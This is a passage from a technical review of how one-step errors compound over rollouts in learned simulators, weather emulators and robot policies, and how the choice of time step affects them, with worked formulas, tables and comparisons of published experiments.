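and when L is near zero the last factor is simply T. The time step now appears only in ε/Δ, the velocity error. A model that misplaces the pen by 0.1 mm in a step of 0.1 seconds is wrong by 1 mm per second. Over ten seconds that mistake adds up to 10 mm if L is 0, to 295 mm if L is 0.5, and to only 2 mm if L is −0.5.

Under contraction, the total error can never exceed the velocity error divided by |L|, however long the rollout. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) describes the extreme case of a system that settles into a steady state, where a learned model can stay stable almost indefinitely because its target stops moving. But the velocity error is ε/Δ, so shorter steps raise the limit unless ε shrinks in proportion. At a pen speed of 10 mm per second, the lane model that steers halfway back in every 10 mm step and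 adds 1 mm of error each time levels off 2 mm from the centre. With 1 mm steps and the same steering per second, each step removes only 7 per cent of the offset. If each step still adds 1 mm of error, the pen levels off 15 mm from the centre.

The formula uses a single L for all errors, although real errors grow in some directions and shrink in others. Ainslie and colleagues found networks with the same largest a but different error growth. The formula also adds up one-step errors as if they all pointed in the same direction. That is reasonable when Δ is small and the model is smooth, because consecutive inputs, and therefore consecutive errors, are nearly identical. If the errors were independent, a thousand errors of 0.0001 would add up to about 0.003 instead of 0.1, and the total would grow as 1/√Δ for constant ε.

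Ainslie and colleagues checked the simple sum on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional test case for chaos, mostly with Δ = 0.001. Of their 29 networks, 27 predict a rate of change, which a numerical integrator turns into the next state. For a typical one of these, a was about 1.0002. The error was close to 11 times the first one-step error after 11 steps and roughly 101 times after 101 steps. By 1,001 steps, the networks' errors were scattered above and below the prediction, as expected, because the derivation requires the elapsed time to be much less than 1. This is good evidence that errors add up, but the experiment barely tests the growth factor, because with a = 1.0002 the total after ten steps is 10.009 times the one-step error instead of 10 times.

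### When shorter steps help and when they hurt

Everything now depends on how fast ε shrinks with Δ.

| One-step error | Velocity error | Effect of halving Δ on the total |
|---|---|---|
| cΔ^(p+1), a numerical solver of order p | cΔ^p | divides it by 2^p |
| bΔ, a fixed mistake in the velocity | b | none |
| ε₀, an error floor | ε₀/Δ | doubles it |

The top row shows only discretisation error. The Euler method has p = 1, so halving the step halves the total error. The usual Runge–Kutta method evaluates the velocity four times per step and has p = 4, so halving the step divides the error by 16.

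In the middle row, the model has learned a slightly wrong velocity and follows it for the same length of time whatever the step size. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove a bound with this structure for generative models of the flow-matching type in *Finite-Time Convergence Analysis of ODE-based Generative Models for Stochastic Interpolants*. Their steps are denoising steps, not time steps, but the Euler arithmetic is the same. The bound adds the error of the starting distribution, the errors in the learned velocity and its derivatives, and the sum of the squared step sizes times some constants. Doubling the number of equal steps halves that last sum and leaves the other terms unchanged.

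The theorem assumes a bound on the velocity error at the points where the solver stops. This is a mild assumption for denoising, because the training target is data minus noise, whose size does not depend on how many denoising steps the sampler takes later. A model of physical time learns from the difference between two recorded states Δ apart, which shrinks with Δ. If the error in learning that difference does not shrink too, the model belongs in the bottom row.

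### The best step size

A model with both a floor and a solver error has ε(Δ) = ε₀ + cΔ^(p+1), so its velocity error is

ε₀/Δ + cΔ^p

Take p = 1, c = 1, ε₀ = 0.0001 and T = 1, with L near 0.

| Δ | Steps | One-step error | From the floor | From the solver | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0101 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
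| 0.005 | 200 | 0.000125 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000101 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

The model with Δ = 0.001 has one hundredth the one-step error of the model with Δ = 0.1, but both end up equally far from the truth. Comparing their one-step errors on held-out pairs would make the shorter step look better. These errors are comparable across time steps only after dividing each by its Δ.

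Setting the derivative of the velocity error to zero gives the best step:

Δ* = (ε₀/(pc))^(1/(p+1))

For p = 1 the best step is √(ε₀/c), here 0.01, and the smallest total is 2√(ε₀c). Because of the square root, lowering the network's floor a hundredfold reduces the total only tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.002, and moves the best step to 0.001. A higher-order integrator reduces the total more. With p = 4, the original floor, and c kept at 1 for comparison, the best step is 0.12 and the total is 0.001. A fixed velocity error b would add the same amount to every row, so it would not change the best step. Nor would an L that does not depend on Δ, since it multiplies every row equally.

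In *Hierarchical Deep Learning of Multiscale Differential Equation Time-Steppers* (2020), Liu, Kutz and Brunton saw the U-shape when they trained eight networks on a simple oscillator with steps from 0.008 to 1.024, and an intermediate step of 0.064 did well overall. Longer steps can help a learned model even where a classical solver needs short ones. An explicit solver for space plasma needs a step short enough to follow the fastest waves, but the learned models in *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* (2026) accumulated less error with longer steps.

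### A wrong response to states outside the data

So far L has described the real system, as if the model handled a displaced state the way nature would. Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, a study of weather models, separate the two:

e_t ≈ (J_g + J_ε)·e_t₋₁ + ε_t

The matrix J_g describes how the true dynamics stretch or shrink a small displacement over one step, and J_ε is the model's error in reproducing J_g. In one dimension, a = 1 + LΔ + η, where η stands for J_ε.

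The true part approaches 1 as Δ shrinks, because a displacement changes little in a very short time. But η need not shrink with Δ, because one-step training leaves the model's response undetermined in directions where the recordings hardly vary. A network given a slightly displaced state may return one that is 1 per cent further out, whether the step represents a tenth of a second or a thousandth.

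If η is fixed, an early error grows by a factor of (1 + η)^(T/Δ), which is exponential in the number of steps. This is the same as adding η/Δ to the growth rate L. The next table uses η = 0.01, T = 1, L = 0 and a one-step error of ε = Δ, for which the total error would be 1 at every step size if η were 0.

| Δ | Steps | Growth of an early error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
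| 0.01 | 100 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 2,100 |

No real rollout would reach the last figure, because the linear approximation fails once errors are large. The trajectory would instead end up in a state unrelated to the true one. This amplification is also worse than an error floor, which makes the total error grow in proportion to the number of steps and can be offset by making each step more accurate. A tenfold gain in one-step accuracy does very little against a factor of 21,000.

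The two remaining networks in the study by Ainslie and colleagues, which predict the next state directly instead of a rate, show how large η can be. At Δ = 0.001 their largest growth factors were 1.049 and 1.062 per step, while the linear part of the true equation gives 1.00025, so nearly all of the excess growth comes from the networks. Per unit of time, the networks amplify errors at rates of 48 and 60, compared with roughly 0.1 for the real system. One of them lost all resemblance to the true trajectory within a few tens of steps, and the other within a few hundred. Most displacements shrank in these networks and only a few directions grew, but one growing direction is enough to make a rollout fail.

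Those measurements come from a single step size, so they don't prove that η stays the same when Δ changes. The argument that it does rests on the network's structure. A network that outputs the next state directly has no Δ in its formula, so only training can make its response approach the true one as the step gets shorter.

Weather models give some evidence on how early the shift begins. Cai and Lin used a version of Microsoft's Aurora model, adapted to the region around Taiwan, to produce forecasts one hour ahead, a single step. The maps looked the same as real ones, but a small classifier working on the model's internal features distinguished forecasts from real states with close to 100 per cent accuracy. So the inputs are already outside the training distribution at the second step, and a shorter Δ would not obviously prevent this, since every pass through the network can introduce detectable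 differences. However, the classifier does not measure η, because a model can still respond well to inputs that a classifier easily recognises.

A wrong response can also reduce the total error. If η is −0.01, the model pulls every displaced state back by 1 per cent per step, and the accumulated error levels off at about 100 one-step errors for any Δ. A pull of fixed strength per step can therefore limit the accumulation from an error floor at every step size, which a pull of fixed strength per second cannot.

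When η is positive, the best step depends on the horizon. With η = 0.01 and the floor and solver error from the earlier example, the best step for T = 0.1 is still about 0.01. For T = 5, it is about 0.035, which gives a total error of 0.42, compared with 2.9 at Δ = 0.01. In *Kastor* (2026), a study of learned simulators for physical equations, the best step also varied with how far ahead the model had to predict, and short steps often worked best at short range.

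### The εT² bound in seconds

The quadratic bound from imitation learning leads to the same place by another route. For H decisions with error rate ε, it limits the extra cost to εH², where each step costs at most 1. To express the cost in seconds, count a step spent in the wrong place as Δ seconds lost. With H = T/Δ, and T now a physical duration, the bound becomes

ε · (T/Δ)² · Δ = εT²/Δ

In a ten-second task with an error rate of 0.001 per decision, the learner loses at most 1 second at Δ = 0.1. At Δ = 0.01 the bound is 10 seconds, which is the whole task, so it guarantees nothing.

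As before, the bound depends on the ratio ε/Δ, which here is the number of mistakes per second. If the error rate falls in proportion to Δ, the bound stays the same at every step size. Under the log-loss result of Foster, Block and Misra, the error rate does fall this way, but only for a policy that can match the expert's actions exactly, which a model of continuous states cannot do.

### Where the error floor comes from

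One source of error is the network's limited precision. A model that outputs the whole next state must reproduce the current state almost perfectly, or its error will hide the small change between them. If the pen is 800 mm along the sheet and moves 10 mm per second, then at Δ = 0.001 the correct output is 800.01 mm. Many networks use 16-bit numbers to save memory, and between 512 and 1,024 the common 16-bit format can only represent multiples of 0.5. Even with finer arithmetic, a network of limited size rarely reproduces its input to one part in 80,000. The usual fix is to have the network output the displacement and add it to the current state, as Liu, Kutz and Brunton did in their oscillator experiment. The network then doesn't need to reproduce the 800, but the displacement it outputs still has errors.

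Measurement error in the data is another source. Suppose a pen moves at 10 mm per second and a camera records its position with a random error of about 0.1 mm. The velocity that a model infers from two consecutive positions is then off by about 1.4 mm per second at Δ = 0.1 seconds and by about 141 mm per second at Δ = 0.001 seconds.

Much of this averages out over many pairs, but one part does not. The recorded paths wobble around the centre line with a variance of about 1 mm², and the camera adds 0.01 mm², so about 1 per cent of the variance in the recorded offsets comes from the camera. The best prediction of the next offset from a recorded one is therefore 1 per cent smaller than the draughtsman's steering alone would make it. Even with unlimited data, a model will learn this 1 per cent reduction as if it were steering, at every step size. At Δ = 0.1 it adds 0.1 per second to the draughtsman's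 real pull of 0.5 per second. At Δ = 0.001 it adds 10 per second, and the model straightens out every wobble about 20 times too fast. The reduction is an example of an η that does not shrink with Δ, though here η is negative.

Short steps also let a model achieve a low error by copying the last state. At Δ = 0.001, a model that returns its input unchanged is wrong by only 0.01 mm per step, which looks excellent in a test on recorded pairs, but in a rollout its pen never moves. Learning the correct movement would lower the squared error by only 0.0001 mm², compared with 1 mm² at Δ = 0.1. If training stops once the loss is no longer falling noticeably, a model with short steps will have learned less of the velocity. The car that keeps braking because it was braking a moment ago is an example of the same shortcut.

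Copying also limits the error. A model that predicts displacements can always output zero, so training should not leave its velocity error much above the true speed. The error therefore stops growing as 1/Δ around that level, where the rollout stands still.

The last source of error is randomness in the process itself. Under the stochastic equation dx = u dt + σ dW, the change over one step divided by the step length Δ equals u plus noise of size σ/√Δ, so shorter steps give noisier estimates of the velocity. They also give more estimates, and the two effects cancel exactly. If u is constant, the average of the estimates is the last position minus the first, divided by the duration S of the recording, and its error is σ/√S. With σ = 1 mm/√s, a 100-second recording gives the velocity to within about 0.1 mm/s, whether it contains a thousand points or a hundred thousand.

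Statisticians have established this result in general. *Efficient estimation for ergodic diffusion processes sampled at high frequency* (2024) shows that the error in a velocity estimated from n observations spaced Δ apart can shrink no faster than 1/√(nΔ), where nΔ is the length of the recording. More frequent observations do, however, make the estimate of the noise strength converge faster. *Eigenfunction martingale estimating functions and filtered data for drift estimation* (2021) reports simulations with closely spaced observations in which the length of the path also mattered more than the number of points on it.

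Strictly speaking, this randomness does not create a floor, because for a recording of fixed length the velocity error stays the same as Δ shrinks, which is the neutral case. If the number of training pairs is fixed instead, as when storage or computing time limits the dataset, the total error grows as 1/√Δ. Ten thousand pairs cover 1,000 seconds at Δ = 0.1 but only 10 seconds at Δ = 0.001, so the velocity error rises from 0.03 to 0.3 mm per second.

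Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation*, work out such a trade-off exactly. Their task is to estimate the average cost that a noisy linear system runs up over a trajectory, given a budget of B measurements. With steps of size h, the mean squared error is about

c₁h² + c₂/(hB)

Long steps approximate the continuous cost poorly, while short steps leave too few trajectories when the total number of measurements is fixed. In the simplest case, with 10,000 measurements, the error is smallest with about 400 trajectories of 25 measurements each. The measurements are perfectly accurate, so the added error from short steps comes entirely from the system's randomness. Estimating a cost is easier than training a generator, but the expression for its error has the same form as the velocity error with a floor.

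### Models that predict a rate

One might object that small steps should be safe if the network predicts a velocity u(x) and the computer multiplies it by Δ, because the one-step error is then proportional to Δ.

The results on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation support part of this. The growth factor of a rate-predicting model is 1 plus Δ times the network's sensitivity to its input, so it approaches 1 as Δ shrinks unless the sensitivity rises to match. None of the 27 rate-predicting networks amplified errors at a rate above 0.34 per unit of time, while the two direct networks had rates of 48 and 60. The model must multiply the network's output by Δ, however. Many networks add a predicted change to the current state without this factor, and Ainslie and colleagues note that such schemes do not converge to the continuous equation as the step shrinks.

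The networks were stable because they had learned a rate that is too smooth and largely ignores the finest ripples. In the true equation these ripples die out so fast that Euler steps of 0.001 applied to the exact linear equation would amplify them by a factor of about a thousand per step. The training data also came from a simulation, with no measurement error. A rate-predicting model trained on the camera's recordings would learn the spurious pull of 10 per second just as a direct model would, because the error is in its training targets.

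Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, offer a theoretical argument for the objection. Their model predicts how a robot's surroundings change, and it receives Δ as an extra input. It learns from steps between 1 and 50 milliseconds, and its update is

z_next = z + d(z, action, Δ) · τ(Δ), with τ(Δ) = log₁₀(Δ) + 5

where z is the model's internal state and Δ is in seconds (τ is set to zero if the formula gives a negative number). Suppose that Δ̄ is a step short enough to capture the system, meaning that the true average velocity over any shorter step differs from that over Δ̄ by less than a small tolerance κ. Their lemma limits the error in d at any shorter step Δ to

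2κ + (error in d at Δ̄) · (Δ/τ(Δ)) · (τ(Δ̄)/Δ̄)

Nhu, Son and Lin conclude that training at the long step lowers the limit on the error at every shorter step, and they conjecture that improvements carry over in the same way.

The error in d is not a velocity error, however. To get one, multiply by τ(Δ) and divide by Δ:

velocity error at Δ ≤ 2κ·τ(Δ)/Δ + velocity error at Δ̄

The last term is the neutral case, in which the shorter step has the same velocity error as the longer one. The additive 2κ becomes a floor. Its contribution grows about 27-fold as the step shrinks 50-fold, because τ changes slowly, from 3.7 at 50 milliseconds to 2 at 1 millisecond. With κ = 0.0001, it rises from 0.015 to 0.4.

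Half of the term can be dropped, because the proof in the appendix gives a tighter value for the κ that comes from the true dynamics, which adds only κ to the velocity error at any step size. The other κ comes from assuming that the trained network obeys the scaling rule between step sizes to within κ. The argument gives no reason for that tolerance to shrink with Δ, so the upper bound still grows as Δ shrinks. This does not prove that the error grows, but it means the lemma doesn't prove that small steps are safe. The lemma also covers only a single step, so it gives no bound on η.

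Nhu and colleagues tried multiplying by Δ itself instead of τ, which would have made d a true rate, but training failed to converge on some tasks. They attribute this to the numerical difficulty of tiny changes spread over several orders of magnitude. With the logarithmic τ, d is not a rate per second. For a constant velocity, d must be 27 times smaller at 1 millisecond than at 50, and the network has to learn this scaling from data.

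Predicting a true rate does protect against a change of step after training. Suppose an engineer trains x_next = x + Δ·u(x) on pairs of states 0.1 seconds apart and then runs it with Δ = 0.01. The network's velocity error stays the same, so a wrong response to displaced states now adds a fixed amount of error per second rather than per step. But the network has learned the average velocity over 0.1 seconds, and the shorter steps only repeat that average. To gain accuracy from them, it would need training pairs 0.01 seconds apart, where the same measurement error would change the velocity ten times as much.

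## Experiments that change the time step

Several groups have trained models on the same forecasting task with different time steps. Their results mostly show the U-shape that the best-step formula predicts, with high error at very short and very long steps. The best step depends on the forecast range, the quantity being predicted and how the model was trained.

### One weather model, five time steps

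GEM-3, the weather model of Levang and colleagues, takes the time step Δ as an extra input, so one set of weights can advance the forecast by 1, 3, 6, 12 or 24 hours. Each training example uses one of these steps, chosen at random, and the target is the weather that much later. Weather is more uncertain 24 hours ahead than one hour ahead, so the 24-hour examples would otherwise dominate the loss. The team therefore multiplied each loss by √(24 h/Δ), which gives a 1-hour example about five times the weight of a 24-hour one.

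They then started forecasts from 37 dates in 2025 and ran the model with each time step. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole set of forecasts with the weather that followed. Over 15 days, steps from 3 to 24 hours gave similar scores, with 3 and 6 hours slightly better in the first week. The 1-hour rollout began to drift on day 2.

The team also measured how long each rollout took to become worse than climatology, a forecast that gives the usual range of weather for the place and season. Chaos alone can't make a forecast worse than climatology, because once a perfect model loses track of individual storms, its forecasts spread over the usual range for the season and its score settles at the level of climatology. A model that scores worse than that has errors of its own. The 1-hour rollout became worse than climatology after about 10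 days, and the 24-hour rollout after about three months.

The 1-hour rollout lasted ten days, or 240 steps, and the 24-hour rollout lasted three months, or about 90 steps. Suppose that a rollout fails when its accumulated error reaches a certain size, and that one-step errors simply add up. A 1-hour step then makes 90/240, or about 0.38, of the error of a 24-hour step. It would have to make only 1/24 of that error for the two rollouts to last the same number of days. Dividing each one-step error by the step length gives a velocity error about nine times as large at 1 hour as at 24 hours. If one-step errors were independent, their total would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. A 1-hour step would then make about 0.61 of the error of a 24-hour step, and the velocity error would be about 15 times as large.

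This estimate ignores how earlier errors grow or shrink. But cutting the time step 24-fold reduces GEM-3's one-step error less than threefold, so GEM-3 behaves much more like a model with an error floor than one with a fixed velocity error.

### Better first steps, worse rollouts

Levang and colleagues tested whether the 1-hour rollout drifts because one network has to handle five different time steps. They trained specialists, networks of the same design that each learned only one time step. The 1-hour specialist was slightly more accurate than the shared network over the first few steps, but then accumulated error much faster. At 6 hours the two kinds of network were nearly identical over 15 days. At 24 hours the specialist was better for about a week, and then the scores converged. Sharing the weights therefore reduced the drift at 1 hour, even though the specialist had the lower one-step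 error.

To find out what goes wrong in these rollouts, the team studied the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up. They averaged this height over the tropics and over the middle and high latitudes of each hemisphere, and measured how much the three averages differed from the real ones. They also compared the strength of ripples shorter than about 670 km with their strength in real weather.

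At 1 and 6 hours, the averages drifted much less in the shared network than in the specialists. But at 6 and 24 hours, the specialists kept the ripples at almost exactly the right strength, while the shared network made them too strong, and the excess grew over the rollout.

The team suggests that smoothing explains the results. A forecast has to smooth small ripples very little over an hour but considerably over a day. A network that makes both forecasts with the same weights seems to compromise, smoothing enough to limit drift at short steps but too little at long ones. The extra smoothing at 1 hour would then be an example of a negative η, a response that shrinks displaced states a little at every step. This explanation fits the results, but the team did not measure the response directly.

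A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the response matters. Temperature, pressure and the height of pressure levels closely follow the season and the time of day. GEM-3 subtracts the usual value of these quantities for the place, date and hour before the network runs and adds it back afterwards, so the network handles only the departure from normal, called the anomaly. The team did not do this for wind and moisture, which depend less directly on the sun's heat, or for quantities such as rain that cannot fall below zero.

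The anomaly version had effectively the same first-step score as a version that skipped this subtraction, but it was more stable in rollouts, most clearly at the shortest time steps. Since the one-step error was the same, the gain probably came from how the network responds to its own slightly wrong outputs. In the anomaly version, a normal state is always zero, which may be easier for a network to return to than a target that changes with the seasons.

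### Separate networks for each step

Before GEM-3, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) had already tested taking fewer steps in *Pangu-Weather*. They trained four networks of the same design for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A one-week forecast takes 168 runs of the 1-hour network, 28 of the 6-hour network or 7 of the 24-hour network. Accuracy fell very sharply with 168 runs, sharply with 28 and much less with 7.

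All four networks trained only on single steps, and each could start from any hour in 39 years of data, so the longer steps had no advantage in the number of examples. But the comparison covers only March 2018. All four networks were also still improving when training ended, so more training might have changed the differences between them.

The study's error measure, root-mean-square error, may also favour long steps. *Kastor* points out that a model can lower this error by producing smoother maps as uncertainty grows. A storm forecast in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the storm occurs and once where it was forecast. A single 24-hour step that predicts a blurred average avoids part of this penalty, while a chain of hourly steps may keep the storm sharp but misplace it. GEM-3's score does not reward blurring in this way.

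*Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* cites the 2023 journal version of the Pangu-Weather study for the claim that weather models accumulate less error over 15-day forecasts as the time step grows from 1 to 24 hours. The 2022 preprint supports the trend toward less error with longer steps, but its test ends after 7 days. The GEM-3 results cover 15 days, and most of the improvement in them comes from lengthening the step from 1 to 3 hours.

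The plasma study also includes its own experiment, with models that imitate a simulation of the solar wind flowing past the Earth's magnetic field. The training data are one snapshot per second from 12 minutes of each of four simulated runs. For steps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the team kept every snapshot, every second one or every third one, which leaves 2,880, 1,440 or 960 snapshots. They gave each network the same number of weight updates, so the 3-second network went through its dataset three times as often as the 1-second network did.

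In 30-second forecasts, the networks with 2-second and 3-second steps had smaller errors than the 1-second network in every variable, except at a few early points. The longer-step networks had fewer distinct training examples, but that should have made their errors larger, so it can't explain their advantage. The evidence is limited, however, because the test data are the last minute of the same four runs, the error measure is again the root-mean-square error, and a range of 1 to 3 seconds is too small to show where steps become too long.

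### Where longer steps stop helping

Levang and colleagues found an upper limit on the useful time step. They trained a shared network on steps of 6, 24 and 48 hours, and a specialist network for each step. Both 48-hour models were significantly worse than the 24-hour ones, and including the 48-hour step also made the shared network worse at 24 hours. Since the 48-hour specialist was worse too, sharing weights was not the only problem.

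In the best-step formula, the error at long steps comes from a numerical solver, which GEM-3 does not use. Its 48-hour step fails because the jump is hard to learn. Two days contain two cycles of day and night, and small differences in the starting state have more time to change the outcome. The team thinks that a larger network, or one that passes information directly between distant parts of the globe, might learn it, but the extra computing would cancel out the computing saved by taking fewer steps.

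The limit varies with the system and the forecast range. *Kastor* takes a network already trained on many kinds of simulated physics and trains it further on ten datasets, including sound waves, chemical patterns and heated fluids. It compares time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 saved frames in forecasts up to 32 frames ahead.

A four-frame step was a better choice than a one-frame step on eight of the ten datasets. For forecasts only four frames ahead, however, four one-frame steps beat a single four-frame step on six of the ten. The four-frame step usually caught up later, as errors built up over the greater number of one-frame steps. After 32 frames, the four-frame step gave visibly smaller errors around the shocks in simulations of colliding shock waves.

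On the other two datasets, a suspension of swimming particles and a fluid heated from below, one-frame steps performed best at every range. The team suspects that the frames were already far apart. The particle simulation, for instance, saved only one frame in every 625 steps. If this is right, the shortest available step was already as long as the best step, or longer. Comparing frame counts between datasets is therefore not very informative, because one frame is a longer step in some systems than in others.

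### Mixing long and short steps

If short steps are better early in a forecast and long steps later, a forecaster can combine them. Bi and colleagues always used the longest steps that fit. For a forecast 23 hours ahead, their system runs the 6-hour network three times, the 3-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice, which makes 6 runs instead of 23. A forecast 24 hours ahead takes one run of the 24-hour network. But the maps for hours 23 and 24 come from different chains of runs, so the hour-by-hour sequence may not be smooth.

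The operational version of GEM-3 avoids this problem because each forecast is one chain. It trained only on 6-hour and 24-hour steps, and it uses 6-hour steps up to day 14 and 24-hour steps after that. A 126-day forecast takes 168 steps (56 short and 112 long), compared with 504 if every step covered 6 hours. In a test from 104 start dates, forecasts with this schedule matched or beat the European weather centre's extended-range ensemble up to 46 days ahead. The model also outputs the lowest and highest temperature within each step, so a 24-hour step still gives the day's extremes.

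In *Kastor*, the main network moves ahead four frames at a time, and a second network half its size fills in the three skipped frames, using the frames on both sides. The main network never takes the filled-in frames as input, so mistakes in them cannot build up. For long forecasts, the two networks together need about five eighths as much computation as a one-frame rollout. The paper also suggests starting with a few one-frame steps and then switching to four-frame steps, as GEM-3 does with hourly and daily steps, but leaves this for future work.

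### Fast and slow quantities in the ocean

Quantities in the same system can also need different time steps. In *Building Ocean Climate Emulators*, Subel and Zanna (2024) used data from a detailed climate simulation to predict sea surface currents and temperature in four regions. They tried time steps of 1, 2 and 5 days and varied rollout training, in which the model trains on several consecutive steps and receives its own output as input after the first.

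The table gives the correlation between predicted and true departures from normal ten days into a forecast, for two of the regions. A correlation of 1 is perfect. The last row is for a forecast that leaves the starting state unchanged.

| Step (days) | Steps per training rollout | Days covered | Temperature, African Cape | Northward current, African Cape | Temperature, South Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
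| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| No model | – | – | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

In the first three rows, longer steps make the temperature forecast much better and the current forecast slightly worse. Sea temperature changes slowly, so the true change over one day is small compared with the network's error, and many daily steps mostly add error. In the African Cape region, only the 5-day model with four training steps beats a forecast that keeps the starting temperature unchanged, and in the South Pacific no model does. Currents change faster, so short steps help more in forecasting them. This matches the best-step formula, which gives a longer best step for a quantity that changes slowly.

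A single network that predicts both currents and temperature has to use the same time step for both. Subel and Zanna got their best results for currents from the daily model trained with longer rollouts, which also predicted temperature much better than the standard daily model.

### What else changes with the step

The ocean table also shows that most of these comparisons change the length of the training rollout along with the time step. In its first three rows, every model trains on four consecutive steps, which cover 4, 8 or 20 days, so the model with 5-day steps trains on its own output much further ahead than the daily model. When all three models train on rollouts of 4 or 5 days, the African Cape correlations for temperature are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.79 for steps of 1, 2 and 5 days, and most of the gain from longer steps disappears. In the South Pacific they are 0.47, 0.76 and 0.89, and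 nearly all of the gain remains. Subel and Zanna conclude that a model of slow quantities has to train over several days, using either longer steps or more of them. The South Pacific figures suggest that step length also matters by itself, at least in some regions.

GEM-3 has the same confound on a larger scale. The networks in the five-step comparison finished their training with rollouts of 12 steps, which cover half a day with 1-hour steps and 12 days with 24-hour steps. Twelve days is longer than the 1-hour rollout stays useful. Levang and colleagues added these long rollouts to try to stabilise the shortest steps. They helped, but error still grew with the number of steps. Covering 12 days with 1-hour steps would take training rollouts of 288 steps, which would need a great deal of compute.

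*Kastor* reports giving the one-frame model extra training on four-step rollouts, which cover the same stretch as one four-frame jump. On datasets where four-frame steps were clearly better, this closed only part of the gap. On one dataset of sound waves, it maintained or improved the one-frame model's short-range performance and made the model competitive with the four-frame model at long range. Rollout training therefore accounts for some of the advantage of long steps, but probably not all of it. The Pangu-Weather results also support this, since the 24-hour step performed best even though none of the networks had rollout training.

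Network size is another confound. Most of these studies use the same network design for every step length, so models with shorter steps use more computation per forecast. For the same forecast, a 1-hour rollout runs the network 24 times as often as a 24-hour rollout. With a fixed amount of computation, the 24-hour model could use a much larger network, and the best step would probably be longer. *Kastor* found that larger networks were more accurate, but it compared step lengths using its smallest network. Without an experiment that varies both network size and step length, it is hard to say how much of GEM-3's 48-hour failure comes from the weather and how much from the limited size of its 134-million-parameter network.

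### Faster commands for robots

In robotics, short time steps can make movement smoother, a practical advantage they don't have in forecasting. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares policies that send a robot arm 15 or 60 target positions per second. At 15 per second, the targets are far apart and the arm speeds up and brakes for each one, while at 60 it can keep moving. With Diffusion Policy, wiping a vase took about 40 seconds at the low rate and 12 at the high rate.

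The team trained three policies at both rates and compared their outputs with recorded human demonstrations. Diffusion Policy became more accurate and smoother at 60 commands per second. OpenVLA-OFT and PI0.5, which build on large networks pre-trained on images and text, produced much more jitter.

Diffusion Policy also gained on the real arm. Trained at 60 commands per second, it peeled a cucumber in 45 of 50 trials and drew a straight line on a whiteboard in all 50. Trained at the lower rate, with a computer interpolating the missing commands, it succeeded in 38 of the peeling trials and 42 of the drawing trials. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of a shorter step giving a better result over a whole task.

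All three policies, however, predict action chunks that cover 0.8 seconds at both rates, as 12 commands or as 48. The higher rate therefore does not make a policy feed its results back into itself more often, as a shorter step does in a weather rollout. The comparison tests how precisely a network can produce closely spaced outputs, but it leaves out most of the compounding.

The size of each policy's error explains much of the difference between them. Wang and colleagues treat 120 mm per second as the fastest safe speed, which allows 2 mm per command at 60 commands per second and 8 mm at 15. In the whiteboard task at 60 commands per second, the average position error was 0.34 mm for Diffusion Policy, 1.24 mm for PI0.5 and 7.59 mm for OpenVLA-OFT. Diffusion Policy's error is about a sixth of the 2 mm limit, while OpenVLA-OFT's is almost four times the limit, so its neighbouring targets can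 easily be in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues attribute much of OpenVLA-OFT's error to rounding, which matters more when the true movements are small.

To fix this, they compress each chunk of 48 commands into 12 steps of a learned code. The policy predicts the code, and a small decoder turns it back into 48 commands. The policy then predicts as few steps as at the low rate, while the arm still receives 60 commands per second. With this change, OpenVLA-OFT peeled the cucumber in 37 of 50 trials, up from 14.

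## Adding noise to the dynamics

Longer steps give a model fewer chances to go wrong, but some tasks need short ones. Shen and Cheng report a model that kept working at short steps where two others failed. They tested it on paths that together form the letter Y. Each path runs straight until time 4.5, then turns 30 degrees to the left or right without changing speed. A good model generates both branches and nothing in between.

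The other two models were DDIM, which samples from a diffusion model, and Rectified Flow, a form of flow matching. Both build each new state from pure noise, and all three models used the same network design. Shen and Cheng trained them at two densities, which they describe as the number of steps per path. Their appendix lists 100 sampled points for the low density and 1,000 for the high one but doesn't give the number of paths, so the exact step counts are unclear. If the number of paths was the same, each path had ten times as many steps at high density. At low density, all three models generated both branches. At high density, only Shen and Cheng's model did.

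The evidence consists of pictures of ten generated paths per model. Ten paths can show that a model reaches both branches, but not whether it reaches them equally often. Shen and Cheng don't report how many paths ended between the branches. They "speculate" in the text that covariate shift caused the failures, but state it as fact in the caption of the same picture. They don't measure how far the models' inputs moved from the training data.

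### A network for the velocity and a network for the noise

Shen and Cheng's model follows the stochastic differential equation introduced earlier, with one network for the velocity u and another for the noise strength σ in each coordinate. Given the current state, the next state therefore has a normal distribution, and its log loss has a simple formula. If d is the recorded displacement over one step, the loss for that step is, up to a constant,

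½ Σ_i [ Δ·(u_i − d_i/Δ)²/σ_i² + log σ_i² ]

where i runs over the coordinates. A larger σ makes the first part smaller, but it raises the logarithm, so the model cannot lower its loss simply by making the noise large.

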